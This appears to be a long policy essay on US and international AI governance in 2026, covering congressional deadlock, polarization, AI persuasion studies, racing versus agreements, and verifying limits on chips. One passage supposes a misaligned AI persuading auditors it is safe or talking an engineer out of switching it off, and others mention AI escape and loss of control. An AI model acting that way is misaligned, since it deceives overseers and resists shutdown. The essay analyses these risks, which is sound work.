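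Four House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session until it advanced bipartisan safeguards, NBC Palm Springs reported on 11 September in *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). Within a week, 107 Democrats were asking him to cancel the recess and hold a vote (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson warned that hasty rules would lose the race to China, and argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right and that AI companies bore responsibility, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and regulate themselves.

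Seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte, also wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for immediate legislation. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Johnson instead cancelled Thursday's votes, and the recess began a day early. Members were not due back until 9 November, after the elections.

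Party deadlock only partly explains why Congress did not vote on safeguards. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and many Democrats were asking to vote for safeguards. The immediate obstacle was that the leaders who schedule votes did not want one yet. An approaching election probably made them less willing to give Democrats a success. But even without an election, Johnson would have had reasons to avoid a vote, because he worried about China and trusted the companies.

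Passing a law in September might not have reduced the danger much either. Proposals before Congress ranged from transparency rules to a federal "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence. One bill would have waived antitrust law so companies could coordinate on safety standards. Delaying that waiver affects the race between companies fairly directly, because Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown needs this kind of legal permission.

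### What the states can do instead

States have enacted AI laws despite the deadlock in Washington. Broadband Breakfast notes that an industry group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. New York's RAISE Act is one of the more relevant to loss of control. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that the legislature passed requires AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and make sure their models do not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

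Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) lists California, Colorado and Illinois as leaders in AI oversight. It also says that much of the new state legislation covers issues such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and discrimination, which have little to do with losing control of AI. Democrats run the governments of California, New York and Illinois, so laws there are better evidence of what a single party can do than of division being harmless. Connecticut's AI bill of May 2026, which had support from both parties, is a better example of cooperation.

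US states also cannot sign treaties or restrict exports, so they can do very little if the danger comes mainly from rivalry with China. But a few large states could do a lot if it comes mainly from careless companies, because the leading developers would not want to give up customers there.

### Promises that may not outlast a president

Congress can fail to pass safeguards, and a president can quickly remove existing ones. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2020), American commitments abroad now also expire at the end of each administration.

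A treaty is harder to abandon, but it needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote. Roll Call's *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most* (2022) reports that the Senate often cannot reach that number, largely because of polarization, so presidents make other agreements that do not require it. Jeffrey Peake, a political scientist at Clemson University, wrote a book about the decline in the use of treaties. Lawfare, which interviewed him, describes the decline as long and slow, so recent political bitterness is probably not its only cause.

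Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the broader argument in *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he expects polarization to make it harder to take political risks such as signing treaties. He also expects it to make commitments less believable, because policy swings when the other party takes office, and to keep the country from learning from failure, because the parties disagree about what went wrong. The reaction to the attack on Hugging Face fits his point about learning. Some members of Congress took the attack as a warning, while Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax".

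The nuclear agreement with Iran is the standard example of a promise that did not last. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, studies it in a book she discusses in an interview, *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026). She notes that opposition at home can help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that Congress will never accept the current terms. But this works only if better terms would win over the opposition. While Barack Obama's government was still negotiating, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal. Obama concluded the agreement without bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it.

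A rough calculation shows how the same problem could affect an AI agreement. Suppose China believes that each presidential election has a 50% chance of bringing in the other party, and that the new government would have a 60% chance of abandoning the agreement. The chance of the agreement ending is then 30% at any one election and 51% over two. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a state held back only if it put the chance of its rival racing below one third. By that standard, China would accept an agreement that had to survive one election but not two.

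Changes of government are less of a problem for an agreement if China could respond quickly. A president who withdraws from an agreement normally does so publicly, and China could speed up its own work the next day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, breaking a common pace is advantageous mainly when rivals take a long time to notice. Changes of government are a greater obstacle to promises to do things that are hard to undo, such as dismantling data centres or handing over chips.

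Myrick has also tested whether foreigners trust the United States less when it is politically divided. For *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022), she surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

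Reading about policy disagreement lowered people's support for future agreements with the United States by about 0.2 points and made them 7 percentage points more likely to doubt that the country would be a reliable partner. It had no clear effect on whether they expected the United States to keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect on any of these outcomes.

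The effects are small, but they came from reading a few sentences, and people in Britain had already heard plenty about American politics. Myrick chose Britain as a difficult test because it is a close ally, and expects larger effects in countries with weaker ties to the United States. China may be an exception, since its government already distrusts Washington and has less trust to lose. None of the participants were diplomats, and none of the questions mentioned AI.

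Division does not seem to make rivals more aggressive. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang (2024) ran a survey experiment in China and examined how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They found no robust evidence in either case that American polarization emboldens US adversaries. If this holds for AI, division is more likely to prevent an agreement with China than to provoke an attack by China.

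### Is AI safety becoming a party issue?

People often judge a policy by who proposes it. Before the 2024 presidential election, Myrick gave 4,000 Americans descriptions of imaginary international crises. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump, but the president's response was the same in both cases. People tended to approve of the response if the president was from their own party and disapprove otherwise. Strong partisans did this most.

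The same could happen to AI safety. If voters come to see it as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians may lose support by agreeing with even a well-founded warning. This is an inference from reactions to imaginary crises, but there are some early signs of it. When Leading the Future, an industry-funded campaign group, hired a Democratic strategist alongside a Republican one, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information. The White House objected to the group working with the other party even though the group, like Trump, wanted light regulation.

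American adults did not divide neatly by party over AI, at least in late 2025. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites two polls. The Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll, 80% wanted government rules on data security and AI safety to stay in place, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly".

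An 80% majority almost certainly includes many people from both parties. If Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents made up 45% of Gallup's sample, at least 56% of them must have agreed, even if everyone else did. But the question combined safety with data security and did not mention China. Fewer people might have agreed if Gallup had asked whether the United States should slow down while China did not.

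In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, polled voters in the districts of Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. Clubic reports that 56% in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risks, and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening local protections. The group opposed the bill, so it had a reason to word its questions to favour its own position, but the gap between the districts is small, at seven points. All of these polls were taken before Trump called the September warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have changed their minds since.

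Each party is also divided internally. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) describes religious and pro-family conservatives who want limits on AI and blame Sacks for Trump's policy. Josh Hawley, a Republican, is leading the Senate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Among Democrats, some support Sanders's ban, while Trahan wants audits. Such divisions can make it harder for leaders to unite a party behind a bill, but Friedrichs and Tama note that they can also produce coalitions across party lines.

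Campaign money reflects the rivalry between AI companies more than the one between parties. According to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Leading the Future's main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic supports opposing groups that want stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the best known of these groups, Public First.

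The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June. The side with less money won, so the result is poor evidence that industry can buy the policy it wants. Even so, a politician who reads about such a contest might avoid the subject of AI.

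### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In the same poll, two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

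Some Democrats treat the midterm results as a mandate to regulate AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe candidates who used local anger about data centres to defeat Republicans in Texas and Ohio. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump was unpopular for other reasons. Voters who dislike a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than superintelligence. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia at about the same time, so local bans may move AI development elsewhere without slowing it.

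Both campaign networks claimed success. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Public First could cite the House victories of Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had designed two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

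The change in Congress could make safety legislation stricter but also more partisan. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has rewritten the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would remain in force. The new version would also require companies to disclose work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

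She will probably still need Republicans, because Trump remains president and can veto the bill:

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, the same number needed to override a veto. Even after a large election victory, the minority party can therefore still block a treaty or uphold a president's veto.

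The two parties still cooperate on AI, though. In November two Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Some obstacles to a stronger response come from inside the Democratic party. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they would lose authority.

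### Can AI persuasion make agreement harder?

The fourth route is persuasion by AI, which does not depend on what politicians do. If AI systems are more persuasive than people, campaigns might use them to spread false claims about AI or anything else, and voters might find it harder to agree on what is true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI is. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person.

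| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | How much further AI shifted opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash prizes. They later spent another eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test, canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

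The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it wrote, which was 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

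Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of repeated conversations might last longer, but nobody has tested this yet. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, while real voters can ignore a message or ask someone they trust.

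The evidence that AI persuasion increases political division is weaker than the evidence that AI can persuade people. The experiments measured whether people moved towards a particular position, not whether they moved further apart. An AI that argued for the same policy with everyone could increase agreement, and one that gave accurate information could leave voters better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues worry more that wealthy campaigns might gain influence, or that AI companies might gain it by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

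So far, elections show little sign of such damage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, concludes that AI-made disinformation did not disrupt the midterms and describes voters as quite discerning. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were not discerning at all, but both observations can be true if few voters have long conversations with an AI that is trying to persuade them. Subtle influence would also be hard to detect a few weeks after an election.

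Persuasion could threaten human control more directly than through political division. A misaligned system might convince its auditors that it is safe, or convince an engineer not to switch it off. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but they tested persuasion only on the public, on policy questions. A trained auditor who knows the system may be lying should be harder to fool.

### Would a united country be safer?

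China is a partial test of whether political division makes loss of control more likely, because the Communist Party faces no elected opposition and can impose rules without a contested vote. China's leader has warned of losing control of AI more clearly than Trump has, but CBS News reports that his government has also rejected calls to slow development. Removing party conflict therefore does not by itself remove the pressure to compete.

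One-party rule can also suppress warnings. When the doctor Li Wenliang told colleagues about a new illness in Wuhan at the end of 2019, police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who noticed a dangerous model might hesitate to report it for fear of similar treatment. In the United States, the former Anthropic researcher who accused developers of "gambling with our lives" reached lawmakers of both parties within days.

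The American atomic bomb project is an example of unity in a democracy. Congress paid for it during the Second World War, although very few members knew what it was. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, began asking about its factories. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. The main reason for starting the project had been fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944 American investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued, and nearly all its scientists stayed.

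The Manhattan Project's own physicists checked whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but no outsider could have questioned their answer. Secrecy explains this as much as political unity does. Still, wartime agreement made the secrecy easier to keep, and a national programme to build superintelligence could receive the same kind of trust.

Opposition parties have a reason to look for mistakes that a government would prefer to hide. For example, the incoming Democratic majority plans to investigate what AI companies disclose about safety incidents. A divided Congress might also refuse to fund a reckless programme or to abolish state safeguards. These checks would be much weaker against a president who acted without Congress, and Friedrichs and Tama report that polarization makes it easier for presidents to do so.

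Whether agreement helps also depends on what the parties agree about. Myrick finds that Democrats and Republicans still cooperate in foreign policy areas including military spending and technological competition with other great powers. In November 2026 Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, two months after they had disagreed about an urgent vote on AI safeguards. More agreement of this kind would strengthen the United States in the AI race without necessarily making AI easier to control.

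Research on foreign threats gives some reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would bring the parties together on safety. For her doctoral dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, Myrick examined speeches in Congress, old opinion polls and a survey experiment about a rival power. She found little evidence that threats from abroad reduce polarization at home, since people interpret them through existing political disputes. An escaped AI system is a different kind of threat, with no foreign government behind it, but the parties could still argue about whether to blame the company, the regulators or China.

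## Would a clear leader or an agreement make control safer?

If rivalry is what makes advanced AI dangerous, ending it should make AI safer. One country could get so far ahead that it no longer needs to hurry, or the rivals could agree to hold back and verify each other's compliance. Either would give developers more time, but that helps only if they spend the time on safety and can solve the control problem before it runs out.

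### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a clear lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. A country two years ahead of its rival could spend several months of that period on alignment and still finish first, while one only two months ahead could hardly stop to fix a dangerous flaw. He therefore wants American laboratories to guard their secrets much better, and he expects the government to end up running the superintelligence project.

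In 2026, Amodei argues more cautiously. He wants to slow frontier AI development, but thinks democracies can do so only as far as their lead over China allows (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying alignment then, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve.

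A simple calculation shows how much time a lead can buy. Suppose China is *L* months behind and keeps advancing at the frontier's normal pace, while American developers slow to a fraction *s* of that pace. China catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then the Americans have made the progress that would normally take *sL*/(1 − *s*) months, so the extra time they have gained is:

*L*/(1 − *s*) − *sL*/(1 − *s*) = *L*

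If US developers slow down, the extra time they gain equals their lead over China, however gradual the slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. Using up that whole lead would provide about half of the first year of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers partly depend on American progress. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked and read American research. Without this help, they would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of theirs as a result, a 6.5-month lead would last 26 months, giving 13 months of extra time. Each improvement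 in AI also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its progress. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it, even without an agreement.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months is uncertain because nobody has observed how Chinese developers would do without American models to follow. The American lead in chips looks more secure. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, it cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of chips from Huawei, China's leading supplier, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also says Chinese developers stay close partly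 by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests.

### Who would spend the lead, and on what?

The United States has a lead over China, but no American company can use all of it to slow down, because its American competitors are only a few months away. Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate would deal with this, and so would a single government project, though the government project would also give a few people a great deal of power.

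A leader might also use its lead for something other than safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader safer because the leader wants only to win without a disaster. A real government might use the time to build weapons, and a company might use it to earn more money or get further ahead.

Racing for the lead can also do damage before anyone has gained it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before a more capable one replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value, because a warning helps only if the developer is prepared to stop.

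Supporters of racing reply that slowing down would also slow safety research, which needs the most capable models to study and to use as assistants. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much of the danger also calls for laws, treaties and public debate, and developing models faster does little to speed up legislatures.

To keep its lead, the leader would also have to prevent rivals from stealing its models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, but they would need level 5 to resist the top-priority operations of the strongest states. A country that stole a model could close much of the gap at once if it had the chips and expertise to use it.

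### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing for a decisive advantage defeats itself. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack the project before it is finished, so better security could make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid a serious risk of war:

1. **The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean.** In that case it is not racing for it, and the leader has no need to race either.
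2. **The leader hides its progress.** This would be difficult, because a foreign government can watch the project's data centres, electricity use, suppliers and staff.
3. **The rival thinks it can still win.** It might then prefer competing to fighting, but only in a close race, which leaves no spare time for safety.

A decisive lead is also hard to combine with control of AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene in time. Only very fast improvement would produce a decisive lead, and it would also give developers the least time to adapt their control methods to each new system.

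Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that being first may not be enough to dominate anyone. A state whose AI had reached "level 30" might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They represent the whole argument by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in two stages:

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage |
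|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it should still race if its rival does. But a small change, such as making racing alone worth 3.5 instead of 3, would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but nobody has measured whether racing alone is no better than mutual restraint.

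The trap argument also applies more strongly to some supporters of a lead than to others. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage, and a country that wanted a few months' lead to make its models safer would threaten its rivals much less than one that wanted to overpower them. However, a rival would find it hard to tell the two apart, particularly since Amodei had earlier called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and Beijing already distrusts American calls to slow down.

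In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

### A winner who abuses its power

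Suppose one country wins the race to build superintelligence, and the system does exactly what its operators ask. Katzke and Futerman point out that the operators would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. The operators might be the managers of one company, the head of a government project or a group of security officials. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, some of whom will refuse, whereas obedient AI systems would not refuse.

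Some humans would still direct the AI in this case, so it would not be loss of control, but everyone else might lose power permanently. A policy can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI could make abuse by humans more likely, presumably because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant.

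One answer is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. But a system that can overrule its operators is harder to correct if its judgement is wrong. Developers would have to decide whose orders it accepts and who can change its principles, and they would probably decide badly in a hurried, secret project. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the checks and balances of the American constitution. Those checks survived the invention of nuclear weapons, but AI could run a police force or replace the officials who might resist, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

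Industry leaders acknowledge the problem. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres, have the most expertise and could influence many millions of users. Kumari reports that Altman names two major risks, loss of control and the concentration of power. In a later essay, Amodei proposed banning the domestic use of autonomous weapons and tightening the rules on mass surveillance, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such laws would help most if a country passed them before anyone was powerful enough to ignore them.

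### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement between rivals could avoid creating a single winner, but each side would need to know whether the other was keeping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limiting how much computation developers may use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips, check what owners use them for and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. In the 2025 version of the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and people could keep using today's safe applications.

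Each part of such an agreement needs different evidence:

| What to verify | Possible evidence | What inspectors might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, serial numbers, inspections | Smuggled chips and chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, construction, electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Auditors on site, devices on the chips that record their use | Training split between sites or passed off as ordinary use |
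| Research | Whistleblowers, interviews, audits | Ideas that a few people keep to themselves |

Governments can already detect the construction of very large data centres from outside, but they can't tell from a satellite image whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need inspectors or trustworthy recording devices, and no arms-control agreement has yet tested such devices on AI chips. If Anthropic is right about smuggling, chip tracking would also have to work better than today's export controls.

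Imperfect verification can be enough to persuade a state to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the earlier example of how a belief in a race can create one, it would need to be 67% confident. Suppose it starts out 50% confident, and inspectors who would discover 80% of secret projects find none. Its confidence rises to 83%, which is enough in either case.

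An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also learn military secrets, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from research on why arms control is rare. The problem is worst when a technology has similar military and civilian uses and is present throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would stand out from ordinary AI and nobody would yet depend on it. That seems optimistic while companies train their most advanced models for sale, often on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

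Someone must also respond to violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement, because states that understood the danger would not want to cheat. Their argument holds only if leaders agree about the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

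### How cheaper algorithms weaken a limit on chips

A limit on computing power works because advanced AI currently needs a lot of it, but better algorithms reduce the amount needed for the same result. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today, and that algorithms cut this by two thirds every year. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling. A developer that wanted to train the model in 100 days would need:

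| Years from now | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 3 | about 1,070 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 5 | about 120 | 0.17 megawatts |

In this example, a project that needs a large data centre today would fit in a modest server room in five years, even if chips did not improve. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses. They could also try to restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, but some of this work needs little equipment.

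Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it. An agreement therefore becomes harder to verify the longer governments wait, because algorithms improve in the meantime.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to prevent an arms race by agreement in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A government advisory group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because countries could use much of the same equipment for power stations and bombs. The group proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous operations, starting with the uranium mines. A country that ran its own uranium plant would then be breaking the rules, even if it said the plant was only for power.

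Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

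The disagreement over what should come first could easily recur with AI. The country in the lead wants inspections before it gives anything up, while the country behind suspects that inspections will keep it behind. But a better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme the year before and may not have wanted any agreement. An agreement on AI should be easier in one respect, because neither side yet has a superintelligence to give up. But it is also harder because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall that way.

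The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international project to build AGI, which would be closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal authority. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to end up with a monopoly. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time for work on misalignment, but it could also concentrate power and lead to abuse. MacAskill tentatively prefers his version to a UN-led project because it would be more feasible, though he admits that it would be less likely to include China. If China stayed out, the project could end up in a race with China, even though it was meant to end racing.

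### A one-month pause

MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026, proposes a much smaller first step. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI reached a certain threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic data, would decide when AI had reached it. The threshold should come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously, but before AI could take over or any country had become far more powerful than the rest.

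During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, safety spending, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. MacAskill thinks the United States would gain from this because its rivals would have less reason to steal its technology or attack it.

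The proposal combines an agreement with a lead. MacAskill acknowledges that it works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead and AI improves over months or years, not days. A lead of six to seven months would be enough. But the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore the treaties it had signed, so he suggests that they could require further development to happen in an international project.

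A month is very short for all this, although delegates could prepare drafts in advance and extend the pause. Anthropic's voluntary delay in November was already longer. The convention would also do little for alignment directly, since researchers are unlikely to solve in a month a problem they have failed to solve in years. Its value would depend on whether it led to a longer slowdown. A reader commenting on the proposal argued that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes while neglecting gradual dangers.

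### The least cautious developer

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would still leave other developers to deal with. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several people or organisations can each do something that affects everyone, and each honestly judges whether it would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic, and one of them acting is enough to affect everyone. The result can be a disaster even if they all mean well.

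Suppose that building superintelligence would be a mistake, but that each capable developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, where *n* is the number of developers:

| Developers able to build it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 83% |

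If two of the ten developers made all their decisions together, the chance that at least one developer goes ahead would fall only from 83% to 79%. If both gave up, the other eight would still leave it at 75%. With five developers, a rule that at least three must agree before any goes ahead would reduce the chance far more, from 58% to about 3%.

Real developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent. This makes it less likely that one of them will be uniquely reckless, but more likely that a majority will share a mistake. A majority could also block something safe and useful.

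For now, few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and most of them are American or Chinese. The two governments could therefore control most of the danger if they imposed the same rules on their own companies and limited the supply of chips to everyone else. Good relations between the two presidents would not be enough, because one company in either country could still build a dangerous model. As training became cheaper, other countries and smaller groups would also be able to build such models, and the risk that one of them would do so would grow even if the two largest powers trusted each other completely.

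### What each remedy would leave untouched

The remedies address different parts of the risk:

| Remedy | What it could reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| An American lead | Pressure from China, while the lead lasts | Competition between American companies, theft, attack and abuse of power by the winner |
| An agreement between the United States and China | The race between the two states and the fear of being dominated | Less cautious developers elsewhere and secret projects too small to detect |
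| A worldwide limit on advanced AI | Dangerous development by anyone whom inspectors can find | Gradual loss of control to systems below the limit, and the baseline risk if governments lift it too soon |

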